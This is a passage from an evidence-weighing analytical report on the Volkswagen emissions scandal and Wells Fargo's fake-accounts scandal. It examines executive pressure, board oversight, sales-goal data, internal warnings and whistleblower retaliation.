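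In January 2016, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* newspaper reported on Volkswagen's internal investigation. According to Reuters' account of the article (Carrier Management, 2016), the software was an open secret in the engine department, where staff had discussed it as early as 2006. They felt pressure from the Management Board to find an affordable clean diesel for America. The internal report, which drew on testimony from an employee involved in the fraud, described a culture of "we can do everything" in which it was not acceptable to say that something couldn't be done. So the department chose fraud over telling the board. Staff also took comfort in believing that regulators' usual methods would not detect it.

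The employee had reasons to blame the culture. Prosecutors were investigating him, and Volkswagen had promised not to dismiss staff who came forward by the end of November 2015. But his testimony also incriminated him, and the guilty plea a year later confirmed that knowledge of the software was widespread in the department. He had also tried to raise the alarm in 2011 with a senior manager outside the department, who did nothing. As in the plea, a manager ignored bad news, and the article mentions no punishment.

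If he was right that engineers never told the board, then they feared its reaction to a failed engine because of how leaders had reacted to lesser disappointments, and they did not test whether that fear was justified. (In the SEC's disputed account, engineers told Winterkorn in November 2007, a year after the decision.) The stories about paint and steering wheels are relevant because they show what employees had to base their judgement on.

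The closest reported link between one of Winterkorn's targets and cheating concerns carbon dioxide rather than NOx. In March 2012 he announced that Volkswagen would cut its cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 30% by 2015. Engineers later admitted to rigging the figures because the goals were hard to reach, according to a *Bild am Sonntag* report relayed by Fortune (2015). They had tampered with tyre pressures and mixed diesel into the engine oil to make cars use less fuel. City AM's *Volkswagen scandal* quotes the newspaper as saying they had "cheated out of fear of the big boss". One engineer told his supervisors about the practice at the end of October 2015, according to DW's *VW engineer reported CO2 tampering* (2015). Winterkorn had left about a month earlier. His departure may have made it easier to speak, but by then the NOx scandal had also made silence much riskier.

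The facts of this second affair are in doubt. Volkswagen first warned that about 800,000 cars might have false carbon dioxide figures, which could cost it €2 billion. A month later it reported only slight discrepancies in a few models. DW's *German government 'hiding CO2 emissions test results'* (2016) reported that the magazine *Stern*, citing leaked documents, alleged in November 2016 that the transport ministry had helped Volkswagen defuse the matter. An engineer's confession about the manipulation is weak evidence, because the company says it largely failed to find any.

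The testimony best supports the claim that leaders made bad news unpleasant to deliver. The evidence that engineers therefore put results ahead of rules is weaker and comes mainly from one compromised witness and from journalists' reconstructions. These accounts include no email or meeting minutes in which an engineer cites an outburst by Piëch or Winterkorn as a reason for using the defeat device. Regele adds that a company's search for scapegoats after a crisis can distort what people report.

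### The company's diagnosis and the monitor's

RM-SYSTÉM's *Volkswagen making good progress with its investigation, technical solutions, and Group realignment* (2015) reproduces the first results of Volkswagen's own inquiry, which the company published on 10 December 2015. Volkswagen's internal auditors blamed misconduct by individual employees, weaknesses in some processes, and "a mindset in some areas of the Company that tolerated breaches of rules". For example, the procedures for testing and certifying engine-control software could not have prevented the use of a defeat device, and responsibilities for reporting problems were unclear. Hans Dieter Pötsch, the new chairman of the Supervisory Board, described a chain of errors that began with the 2005 commitment to diesel in America. Engineers could not at first meet the NOx limits legally "within the required timeframe and budget".

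That phrase suggests that responsibility lay above the engine department, because engineers did not usually set their own budgets. Matthias Müller, who had replaced Winterkorn, said that the company did not need yes-men, which implies that he thought it had some. Yet Pötsch, who was finance director and sat on the Management Board throughout the fraud, insisted that no evidence implicated members of either board, according to DW.

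Volkswagen's next account, *The Emissions Issue* in its annual report for 2015, attributes the decision to a group in engine development below the Management Board. Like the December statement, it lists individual misconduct and weak processes as causes, but it omits the tolerant mindset. By then Volkswagen faced lawsuits around the world, and an admission about culture might have helped the plaintiffs. The December statement is more informative because it went against the company's interest.

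Larry Thompson, a former U.S. deputy attorney general, examined Volkswagen's culture as an outsider from 2017. His reports as compliance monitor under the plea agreement stayed confidential, but he published his findings as compliance auditor under a civil settlement, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. In his first public report, in August 2018, he said he disagreed with some of the company's attempts to withhold information from him on legal grounds. He counted 176 corrective actions for Volkswagen to take in 2017 and 240 more in 2018, according to Reuters' *U.S. monitor seeks more transparency from VW over emissions* (2018). In remarks quoted in NAFUSA's *Thompson Report* (2018), he said the cultural change still needed was "going to be enormous", and that a company's willingness to hold top executives accountable was a cornerstone of any effective ethics programme.

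The U.S. monitor's confidential findings from earlier that year, which *Bild am Sonntag* obtained, were harsher. He found that Volkswagen had failed to hold senior executives accountable or bring about a "true cultural change", according to Gardner Web's *U.S. Monitor Calls VW's Post-Scandal Reforms "Unsatisfactory"*. Midway through the monitorship, Stephanie Davis, the American subsidiary's head of compliance, said much the same in milder terms. McDevitt quotes her as saying, "We are aware of the fear in our culture right now."

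Thompson was judging Volkswagen's reforms, so his findings are poor evidence of how engineers felt in 2006, but they do show that replacing the chief executive did not quickly change the culture. Davis's remark is harder to interpret, because fear may have outlasted Piëch and Winterkorn without ever having depended on them alone, but the criminal investigation also gave employees new reasons to be afraid. The monitorship ended in September 2020. According to Volkswagen, Thompson's last audit report, in June 2020, found no new violations of the settlements.

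### A board that rarely challenged its managers

Some critics emphasize ownership more than personalities. The Porsche and Piëch families, descendants of Ferdinand Porsche, held more than half of Volkswagen's voting shares. The state of Lower Saxony held about 20%, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund held another large stake, leaving little more than a tenth for everyone else. Employees filled ten of the 20 seats on the Supervisory Board. When the scandal broke, four of the other ten belonged to the families, two to Lower Saxony and two to Qatar. The only outsider was Annika Falkengren, head of a Swedish bank, and one governance expert did not consider her independent because the bank advised a Volkswagen subsidiary.

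The supervisory board members representing employees and Lower Saxony wanted to protect jobs in the state. Observers told Cremer and Bergin that these members let the chief executive run the company largely as he wanted as long as he provided those jobs. In 2014 Volkswagen employed about 593,000 people to make roughly 10 million cars, while Toyota made 9 million with 344,000. Since large job cuts were almost taboo, selling more cars was one of the few ways to raise profits, which may partly explain why Strategy 2018 mattered so much.

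Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a car industry expert at the University of Duisburg-Essen, said that the supervisory boards at Daimler and BMW, unlike Volkswagen's, really did control the chief executive. A stronger board might have asked how Volkswagen had solved a problem that troubled its rivals, though it might still have missed the software. Former board members said that nobody had discussed the engine with them and that technical matters were not their job, and one serving director said the scandal had "not one iota" to do with the board. Hans Hirt, an activist investor, replied that the board had appointed the managers in question.

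Weak oversight can explain why nobody above the engine department uncovered the fraud, but not why an engineer would start one. The board could also act forcefully on some subjects. In early 2015, after falling out with Winterkorn over cost-cutting, Piëch reportedly commissioned a study whose options included closing the huge Wolfsburg factory. He then said publicly that he was "at a distance" from Winterkorn. The employees and politicians on the board sided with Winterkorn, the chief executive, and within weeks they had forced out Piëch, the most powerful man in the company.

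## What Wells Fargo's own records show about sales goals and fake accounts

Most of the evidence about pressure from the top of Volkswagen comes from people's memories, but Wells Fargo kept detailed records. The Community Bank tracked sales by region, branch and banker every day, and the bank kept files on employees it suspected of cheating, so the goals can be compared with the misconduct over about a decade. For their 2017 report, the independent directors had FTI Consulting, a forensic data firm, make this comparison using data the bank supplied.

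### From the annual plan to the banker's day

Tolstedt and Matthew Raphaelson, the Community Bank's head of strategic planning and finance, were responsible for its annual sales goals. They took the number of products sold the year before and added growth. The goals rose every year until 2013. In 2002 a manager proposed growth of 4%, and Tolstedt asked for 10% to 15%. She forwarded the email exchange to the chief executive, adding that she would not let the regions "get away with this". The emails appear in the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, issued against five former executives in 2020.

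Wells Fargo's directors found that managers commonly called the goals "50/50 plans" because the division's leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. The goals were passed down to regions, districts, branches and bankers. Daily and monthly "Motivator" reports ranked managers against one another, and daily scorecards compared every employee with the plan.

Rita Murillo, who managed a branch in Florida until 2010, told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that regional bosses held hourly conference calls on her branch's progress. A former manager in the Pacific Northwest said branch managers had to commit to 120% of their daily quotas. Anyone who fell short was scolded on an evening call with more than 60 other managers.

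The pressure peaked each January. From 2003 the bank ran a campaign called Jump into January, with higher daily targets and extra rewards. According to the OCC, the goal for a single month could reach 12% of the year's total, compared with about 8% if the goals were spread evenly. Bankers listed friends and relatives as prospects and held back accounts that customers had requested in December to count them in January. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than in an average month. This is useful evidence of the goals' effect because the goals rose in January while the staff and their bosses stayed much the same. But customers may also have had less money to deposit after Christmas.

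A former manager of a New Jersey branch said that any daily shortfall at her branch was added to the next day's goal. Suppose a banker has a goal of ten sales a day and can find eight customers a day who want something.

| Day | Goal, with shortfall added | Honest sales | Shortfall carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Thursday | 16 | 8 | 8 |
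| Friday | 18 | 8 | 10 |

By Friday evening the banker has made 40 of the week's 50 sales, or 80%, but has met only 44% of Friday's goal. A colleague who opens two fake accounts a day starts each morning with a goal of ten, so cheating a little from Monday looks much easier than trying to catch up at the end of the week.

The annual plan made the problem worse. If a banker reported ten sales a day, two of them fake, the bank would record all ten and, with 10% growth, ask for 11 the next year. If there were still only eight willing customers a day, the banker would then need three fake accounts instead of two, so a 10% higher goal would require 50% more fakes. If the bank had left out the fakes, the new goal would have been 8.8. In the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Wells Fargo accepted as true in 2020, the bank admitted that senior leaders rarely took account of such sales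 when they set the next year's goals.

Regional leaders understood this and complained that the starting figure was full of "junk" accounts. They asked the division to stop rewarding second current accounts for customers who already had one. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast region, was among the most outspoken. Senior leaders suspected the regions of bargaining for easier goals, which was reasonable in principle, since sales counted for 20% to 25% of the requirements for a regional president's bonus. But in September 2012 a member of Raphaelson's own team wrote that many recent local goals had been "too aggressive and disconnected from realities".

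From 2013 the bank regularly lowered its sales goals during the year, and employees still largely missed them, even though the sales figures included fake and unwanted accounts. This is strong evidence that most staff could not have met the goals honestly, and it is more direct than any known evidence about the demands on Volkswagen's engineers.

### How employees made the numbers

The simplest fraud was to open an account or order a card in an existing customer's name. Sales without the customer's consent made up 39% of the allegations of sales-practice misconduct that the bank recorded between 2008 and early 2016. In 2013 the bank's head of security described setting up a few undercover accounts that belonged to no real person. Within 24 hours two employees had ordered debit cards for these accounts, and each had certified that they had spoken to the customer.

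The bank attached conditions to some sales to make sure they were genuine, and employees found ways to fake those too:

- A new current or savings account earned credit only if it received a deposit, which was $100 in one case. Employees moved money in from the customer's other account, or used their own, and often moved it out again. The bank called this "simulated funding".
- Employees made up PINs for debit cards because they earned credit for signing customers up to online banking, which required a card with a working PIN.
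- An online bill-payment service counted only after the customer had used it to pay a bill, so employees talked customers into making token payments.
- Customer satisfaction affected bonuses. One branch manager falsified customers' phone numbers and told her staff to do the same, which removed at least 192 numbers from the reach of the bank's surveys.

Customers consented to other sales that served no purpose. One branch manager's husband, two daughters, brother and father had 81 accounts between them. Some bankers falsely told customers that a product came only as part of a package. Others gave a colleague credit for a sale, which deceived the bank but not the customer. There was no sharp line between a pushy sale and a fake one, so every count of fake accounts depends partly on how "fake" is defined.

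### What the funding and misconduct data show

The Community Bank measured account quality by the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, began to recover in 2013, and exceeded 95% by 2016.

An empty account is only an indirect sign of a fake one. A customer may agree to open an account and never use it, which one manager compared to buying a bread-maker. FTI could not tell from the account data which empty accounts, if any, customers had not agreed to. The measure could also miss fakes, because an account with simulated funding looked like a good sale. This matters most for the recovery in the funding rate, because by the end of 2013 the rate affected ordinary bankers' bonuses, which gave them another reason to fake deposits as well as to find better customers.

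Allegations of misconduct rose over the same period. In the table, departures are dismissals and resignations that followed an investigation.

| Quarter | Allegations | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2007 | 288 | 61 |
| October to December 2013 | 1,469 | 447 |
| January to March 2016 | 958 | 162 |

The workforce changed a great deal in these years, partly because Wells Fargo took over Wachovia, another large bank, in 2008. Even per employee, allegations nearly tripled between 2007 and the peak, and departures quadrupled. When FTI left out the types of cheating that were unlikely to affect customers, the rise from 2008 was smaller, with allegations per employee doubling and departures per employee rising by half.

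These figures depend on how hard the bank looked for cheating. Until about 2012 it relied on complaints from customers and staff. In the summer and autumn of 2013 it searched its data for the worst cases, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* began reporting on the cheating, so some of the peak probably reflects extra attention. The fall afterwards is also doubtful, because the OCC alleges that the Community Bank stopped its searches from December 2013 until about July 2014 to limit the number of dismissals. When it resumed, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding, and it referred an average of three of them for investigation.

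Another series avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. PwC, an accounting firm, searched account records for the pattern of transfers that simulated funding leaves. The number of suspect accounts peaked in early 2012 and again, slightly lower, in the third quarter of 2013, then declined steadily until the data ended in July 2015. It peaked roughly when the funding rate was lowest and the goals were about to come down, so changes in detection are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

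### How many accounts were fake

PwC's work also produced the public estimates. The original figure of 2.1 million came from a review of 93.5 million accounts opened between May 2011 and mid-2015. In August 2017, Wells Fargo (2017) announced that a second review, covering more than 165 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016, had brought the total to about 3.5 million. The longer period added 981,000 accounts, and most of the remaining increase came from a refined method, which raised the count for the original period to 2.55 million. The magazine CFO noted that the new total matched an estimate by lawyers suing the bank on behalf of its customers.

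PwC looked for unusual patterns of use, such as accounts that customers had hardly touched, so the new total, like the first, probably included some genuine accounts. In other respects the count was too low, because it left out debit cards, which employees often ordered without permission, and all the cheating before 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo’s estimate for unauthorized accounts jumps 67%, to 3.5 million* (2017) reported that the true number remained unclear even after the second review.

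The share of accounts PwC flagged may be more informative than the total. It flagged about 2.7% of the accounts from the original period but about 1.4% of those from the added years. The difference fits the bank's admission that the problem grew much worse from 2010, as the sales plans moved further from what customers wanted.

The flagged accounts did little to inflate Wells Fargo's cross-selling figure, the average number of products per household. FTI calculated that removing them would have lowered the average by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from about 6. Products that customers accepted but did not use inflated it more. The bank closed most empty accounts within 90 days, but unused debit cards could stay in the count for up to four years. Senior leaders eventually recognised that as many as 10% of the products counted had gone unused for a year.

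### Sales pressure and bonus pay

Shearman & Sterling, the law firm that led the directors' inquiry, read 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations between 2008 and 2016. Most had admitted misconduct, and they infrequently gave bonuses as a motive, which supports the directors' finding about sales pressure. Karp, Gonzalez and Desai, in *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report*, contrasted this with the public debate, in which bonuses had been a central theme.

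The files have weaknesses as evidence of motive. The law firm acknowledged that an employee caught cheating has good reason to mention fear rather than greed. Its lawyers also did not choose the files at random, and they read a disproportionate number about managers. But what is known about pay and dismissals supports the same conclusion.

In early 2012, one part of the bonus plan paid a banker $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for 13. The extra $550 was roughly $2 per additional sale. Bankers could earn more under other parts of the plan, and a spokesman told the *Los Angeles Times* that bonuses typically made up 15% to 20% of a personal banker's earnings. That is enough to matter to someone on a modest salary. For tellers, the figure was about 3%.

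Employees who missed their sales goals could lose their jobs. The OCC alleges that the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016, compared with about 5,300 for cheating customers over much the same period. One branch manager received a formal warning after her branch reached 98% of its goal in one quarter and 90% in the next. The bank's head of investigations testified that a boss was almost certain to learn of a missed goal, but that an employee who opened a fake account was very unlikely to be caught. Cheating could therefore seem safer to an employee who mainly feared being fired.

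The Community Bank's chief risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, told regulators in 2015 that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals. The OCC (2025) concluded in its final decision that this was false.

Julie Miller, who worked for Wachovia in Pennsylvania when Wells Fargo took it over, told The News & Observer that in about 2011 the bank almost doubled her branch's sales goals and cut the bonuses for meeting them. If bonuses were the main cause of cheating, this change should have reduced it. Nationally, the suspect transfers peaked soon afterwards, though one banker's recollection isn't enough to settle the question.

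Pay and pressure are hard to separate completely, because after 2010 Wells Fargo based both bonuses and performance ratings on the same sales figures. Abolishing only the bonuses would have left the rankings, the calls and the threat of dismissal in place.

### Los Angeles, Arizona and the people in charge

The California State Assembly Banking and Finance Committee asked why so much of the wrongdoing was in California. The state produced 27.9% of all allegations from 2007 to 2016, partly because the bank had so many employees there. Once FTI adjusted for the number of staff, California was not an outlier, though it was still among the five worst states. Simulated funding was more concentrated, with considerably more suspect accounts per employee in California and Arizona than in other states through 2013. Among the bank's regions, Los Angeles and Orange County ranked first on this measure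 and Arizona third.

Both areas had managers known for extreme pressure. Shelley Freeman ran Los Angeles until 2009. In her January campaigns, district managers in themed costumes formed two lines, and each manager ran between them to a whiteboard to report their sales. In August 2007 Freeman complained by email that her region had reached only 99% of its goal for products sold, because she hated "numbers that start with 9". The region's funding rate was below the bank's average throughout her tenure and above it afterwards, even when FTI excluded accounts with suspected simulated funding.

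Pam Conboy took over Arizona in 2007 and moved it from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years. Witnesses attributed the rise to both good management and intense pressure. Her region extended the January campaign through the year, with "Fly into February" and "March into March", and some of her managers taught branches to sell customers several accounts on the same day. Conboy told one district manager to stay above the 87.5% minimum for funded accounts but warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%.

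This clustering suggests that local bosses made a difference, since they all worked under the same national system. But senior leaders may still share responsibility for it. Some regional leaders blamed the West Coast's problems on its high past growth, which the division's leaders were determined to continue. If they were right, senior leaders gave West Coast managers harder goals than they gave managers elsewhere.

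Senior leaders also spread the harshest methods. Tolstedt, who had run much of California, held Conboy up as a model, and other regional leaders went to Arizona to study her techniques. The bank sent Freeman to Florida after the Wachovia takeover. By September 2012, customers were funding about 71% of new accounts there, compared with 77% across the bank. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo’s Stars Thrived While 5,000 Workers Got Fired* reported that two of the bank's three regional chiefs in 2016 had built their careers in California, and that a former California chief had run the third region until 2014. She said the bank had chosen her for her experience of mergers, not for any reason related to sales practices. Stevens was one of the two chiefs from California in 2016, and her complaints show that not every manager who had built a career there defended the system.

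In the investigation files, branch managers rarely said that anyone had told them to cheat, but bankers and tellers often said that their branch managers had told them to. Only nine of the 1,341 files contain an accusation that a district manager explicitly directed misconduct. The files indicate that pressure from higher up was mostly implicit and that some branch managers turned it into orders. However, the bank's investigators seldom looked above branch managers. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people above that level lost their jobs or resigned over such an investigation.

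The conduct of local bosses can't easily explain why the share of new accounts that customers funded fell across the whole bank for about seven years, then recovered when the division's leaders began to lower the goals and tighten controls. The Wachovia takeover and the financial crisis may have made matters worse, but recorded cases of gaming had already risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. Investigators that year found the cases spread consistently across the company, according to the OCC. Because leaders lowered the goals and tightened controls at the same time, the data can't show which did more to reduce the cheating.

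The number of employees who cheated is still uncertain. The OCC alleged in 2020 that hundreds of thousands had done so over 14 years, an estimate based partly on extrapolation from monthly warning signs of simulated funding. American Banker's *OCC fines three former Wells Fargo executives a combined $18.5 million* reported that the agency referred to "thousands of employees" when it announced its final decisions in 2025. The lower figure is better supported, and it still means that many people in different branches responded to the same goals in the same way.

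## What the board's investigation found about warnings to Wells Fargo executives

Wells Fargo's executives had much of this information years before the public did. The bank's independent directors traced who had warned whom for their 2017 report, using 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. They found that the bank's investigators had identified the cause of the cheating in 2004 and suggested the remedy that the bank adopted in 2016.

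### Early warnings, 2002 to 2010

In the summer of 2002, investigators found that almost an entire branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, had been gaming a sales campaign. Tellers had claimed credit for false referrals, and employees had issued debit cards without customers' consent. The tellers said their managers had told them to do it or had supported it. The bank's insurance against employee dishonesty would normally have required it to dismiss everyone involved, leaving the branch with few tellers or bankers. Several people, including managers, lost their jobs or resigned, and the bank persuaded the insurer to make an exception for the rest.

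A task force then decided to teach staff about gaming and "hold them strictly accountable". Stumpf, then a senior executive, and Patricia Callahan, the head of human resources, both learned of the Colorado case. Callahan remembered it as young employees playing the bonus system without affecting customers, although the staff had ordered cards that customers never requested. She interpreted later reports of gaming the same way.

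In August 2004 a manager in Internal Investigations, the unit that examined employee misconduct, wrote a report on the causes of gaming. He concluded that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating, and that they cheated because they feared losing their jobs. Two other banks had cut dismissals of this kind after changing their incentives. He recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and personnel staff in the Community Bank, among others. But when a task force wrote to Tolstedt and Callahan that December, it left out what the report had said. The directors found no evidence that anyone passed the report further up.

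The bank later admitted that Tolstedt's division had known more than this suggests. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which it signed in 2020 to avoid prosecution, Wells Fargo accepted that the division's senior leaders knew from 2002 that gaming was increasing and that sales goals and pressure caused it. The agreement identifies Tolstedt by her job but not her name, calling her "Executive A". It quotes a 2004 email from an investigations manager who wanted her to be "constantly aware of this growing plague", and another manager's remark in 2005 that the problem was "spiraling out of control". The first email doesn't prove that Tolstedt read such warnings. She may have received the figures without being told the cause, but her own email to Stumpf that year shows that she understood how sales incentives could go wrong.

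In January 2010 bank examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning gaming. She replied that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated and addressed. Her answer could have been true, since people report more when they feel safe. The examiners could have tested it by asking what was causing the complaints. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), a review of the regulator's own conduct, found no evidence that they asked.

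### Objections inside the bank, 2011 and 2012

In 2011 the bank dismissed 13 bankers and tellers at a California branch for faking referrals. The dismissed employees wrote to Stumpf that their managers had condoned the practice and that it was happening across the Community Bank. Stumpf received many complaints about sales pressure, and he or his assistants passed them to subordinates without following up. Around this time the bank's employment lawyers began to see sales pressure as a root cause of gaming.

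A project team led by the division's personnel staff reached a similar conclusion. In 2012 its leader recommended that the Community Bank stop raising sales goals and abolish referral goals for tellers. The division kept the referral goals and lowered its overall goals slightly for 2013. The team's work led mainly to more training and better monitoring, based on the assumption that the goals were sound and the employees were at fault.

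In 2012 Lisa Stevens took her objections to the goals outside the division, to Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer. He asked the Community Bank to explain its goals to the executive committee that oversaw the bank's largest risks. On 11 September, Raphaelson and a colleague gave a presentation that Loughlin remembered as having a lot of jargon and few figures. The written version did not mention unauthorised accounts. Eight days later Loughlin spoke at a meeting of Stevens's managers. Tolstedt then phoned Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin and "toe the line". Loughlin told Stevens he thought the instruction was ridiculous, but he had no authority over Tolstedt. When he asked the division's head of personnel to explain its high staff turnover, Tolstedt objected, and Loughlin waited until the following June.

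Emails from that October show that people close to Tolstedt understood the danger. Raphaelson, who set the goals with her, sent Loughlin a saying by the investor Charlie Munger that high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". The division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, asked a colleague why Tolstedt was "putting together a plan that we know isn't attainable". The colleague replied that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". These messages are better evidence than anything said after 2016, because the participants wrote them a year before the first newspaper story.

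Yet Russ Anderson also softened what others heard. She often challenged the wording of reports that Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, made to the board's audit committee, and in 2012 she told him that his account made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". Bacon forwarded her message to senior auditors and complained that it was a classic case of minimising bad news. The auditors did not follow up, and one later said he had assumed Bacon was dealing with it.

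### From the newspaper to the settlements, 2013 to 2016

After the *Los Angeles Times* published its first article in October 2013, Stumpf asked how many people the bank was dismissing for sales-practice misconduct and learned that it was about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's staff. He and Tolstedt took this as good news, because it seemed to mean that 99% were behaving properly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low.

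The 1% included only employees the bank caught in a single year. Suppose a division has 100,000 jobs, replaces 35% of its staff each year, which is within the range the Community Bank recorded, and dismisses 1% for cheating each year. Over five years it employs about 275,000 people and dismisses 5,000 of them for cheating, or 1.8%.

That November, Callahan wrote to Tim Sloan, then the finance director, that the bank was trying to limit further dismissals while "hoping the LA Times story doesn't become national". Soon afterwards, the division paused its searches for cheating. The directors attribute the pause partly to an attempt to find the root cause. The OCC says the aim was to keep dismissals down, and Callahan's email supports that explanation.

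In early 2014, the board received its first report listing sales practices as a significant risk. In April, members of the executive risk committee heard that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1,000 people the year before. Hope Hardison, the director of human resources, objected strongly to the number and to how little the division seemed to have done. Tolstedt phoned her afterwards and accused her of "bullying" the presenters. But by the end of the year, Hardison and Loughlin believed the division was making progress. In February 2015 they recommended against reducing its managers' pay over the issue, and the rating of sales practices in the risk report fell from high to medium. Both had pressed for answers, and their change of mind does not appear to have been an attempt to hide the problem.

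The city of Los Angeles sued less than three months later. Stumpf wrote to Sloan on 17 May that he would fight the case "to the finish" and that the misconduct was "not systemic". He again cited the 1% figure, and said about two-thirds of those dismissed had only gamed the monitoring, for example by changing customers' phone numbers.

Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee, had asked for a full presentation on 19 May. Stumpf told the staff preparing it to include the number and percentage of employees dismissed. Their draft gave the 1% figure, but someone removed it during a conference call between the Community Bank and the lawyers. Every participant the investigators interviewed said they could not remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of Internal Investigations had defended the figure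 and had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

At the meeting, the committee heard instead about 230 dismissals from a single investigation, which had pursued employees for changing customers' phone numbers only if they had done it 50 times in three months. Tolstedt and her colleagues blamed the cheating on individual employees, not on the sales goals. Even 230 dismissals shocked the directors, who left thinking that the problem was largely confined to Southern California. Stumpf played down what the dismissals meant, but he wanted the committee to see the numbers. The bank also admitted in 2020 that Community Bank leaders had impeded the OCC's scrutiny, and that OCC examiners received information in February and May 2015 that understated the sales pressure and misconduct.

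By the end of 2015, Hernandez believed that Tolstedt was deliberately misleading the board. That December he and the lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, told Stumpf over dinner that she could no longer lead the division effectively. Even so, in February 2016 the board's pay committee accepted Stumpf's request to treat her like his other senior executives, and she kept her job until the end of July.

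The directors say they learned only from the settlements of 8 September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people in just over five years. That is true of the total, but the audit committee had received figures in May showing 1,327 departures in 2014 and 960 in 2015, and in July showing another 483 in the first five months of 2016. From these 2,770 departures in less than two and a half years, committee members could have seen well before the settlements that the problem was far larger than 230 people in Southern California.

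### Why the central departments deferred

Under the bank's "run it like you own it" motto, Russ Anderson reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's central risk department. The division's head of personnel had the same arrangement. Loughlin and Hardison therefore relied for information on people whose careers Tolstedt controlled. Loughlin could take a problem to Stumpf or the board, but otherwise he had to persuade Tolstedt.

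Stumpf favoured this arrangement because he thought it spread risk and let managers make decisions close to the customer. Executives credited it with bringing the bank through the 2008 financial crisis relatively unharmed. Tolstedt's financial results also made her hard to challenge, and Stumpf called her the best banker in America.

The central departments also defined their jobs narrowly. The lawyers concentrated on the cost of lawsuits by dismissed employees, which was small. In one period of a year and a half, all the cases about sales misconduct settled for less than $1 million. Human resources had records on dismissals, turnover and complaints but never combined them. The departments generally assumed that gaming cheated the bank rather than its customers. They counted only financial losses as harm, and until the city sued, nobody recognised that simulated funding could cause customers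 to pay fees.

The auditors rated the Community Bank's controls effective because it detected cheating and dismissed the culprits, so a steady stream of dismissals looked like evidence that the controls worked. In 2012 they reviewed the bonus plans by reading the documents, without interviewing bankers about how the plans affected them. They rated the division's culture "strong" for 2013 and 2014. In March 2016, six months before the scandal broke nationally, they still rated it "satisfactory", based partly on their "observations of Tone at the Top".

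Unlike the other departments, Internal Investigations reported to central departments, and the directors found no sign that the business divisions had influenced its conclusions. It produced the frankest warning, the 2004 report, but had no power over sales goals. Bacon's later written reports gave the number of cases without explaining their causes. Making the other departments equally independent might have produced better information without making anyone act on it.

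Tolstedt may herself have been guessing what her boss wanted. Colleagues did not think Stumpf welcomed bad news or conflict. One of her senior managers recalled a 2012 discussion about abolishing sales goals, but said most of those involved thought Stumpf would refuse. They may have been wrong, since in the summer of 2015 he challenged Tolstedt to try running the division without sales goals. The manager's account is some of the best evidence of implicit pressure among the executives themselves, although it rests on one person's memory of what colleagues believed.

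### What happened to staff who reported misconduct

Wells Fargo had an ethics line for reporting wrongdoing, but some employees who reported fraud lost their jobs. One, a Los Angeles-area manager with good performance reviews, told his superiors and the ethics line that he suspected two of his bankers of fraud. The bank removed him from his post, gave him 90 days to find another within the company, and dismissed him in 2010 when he could not. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles whistleblower complaints, concluded that his reports had contributed to his dismissal, according to the Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate whistleblower, fully restore lost earnings* (2017). He had not worked in banking since his dismissal. OSHA ordered the bank to rehire him and pay about $5.4 million.

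A second case concerned fake accounts directly. A branch manager in Pomona, near Los Angeles, reported that bankers under her were opening accounts and enrolling customers in products without their knowledge or consent. The bank dismissed her in September 2011. OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500 in compensation, according to the Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower*. The bank could appeal both orders, and it planned to contest the larger one at a full hearing, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017).

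OSHA had found retaliation at the bank before. In a case covered in Occupational Health & Safety's *Bank Employee Reports Suspected Fraud, Suffers Retaliation; OSHA Steps In* (2009), the bank moved an employee to another branch after he questioned a co-worker's investment sales.

In a footnote, the directors reported provisionally that they had found no pattern of retaliation against employees who complained about sales practices. The bank's lawyers had listed 115 possible whistleblower cases of all kinds from 2011 to 2016, a period that began after the Los Angeles manager's dismissal. The directors' law firm examined ten of those files and found no documents suggesting deliberate retaliation. It also approached 11 former employees, three of whom agreed to speak. The bank's employment lawyers separately reviewed the files of 885 people, most of whom had given their names to the ethics line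 and faced discipline within a year, and found that eight of the files raised concerns.

Discipline after a call doesn't prove retaliation. Judging the 885 cases would require knowing how often the bank disciplined similar employees who had not called. The OSHA cases establish that some managers who reported fraud suffered retaliation, but not how common this was or how many colleagues heard about it. This is still stronger evidence than exists for Volkswagen's engine department.

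Taking a complaint outside the bank did not guarantee that it would be considered either. Between March 2012 and September 2016, the OCC's bank supervisors received 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices at Wells Fargo. The OCC's reviewers found no documents for eight of them in the agency's filing system.

### How far to trust the directors' account

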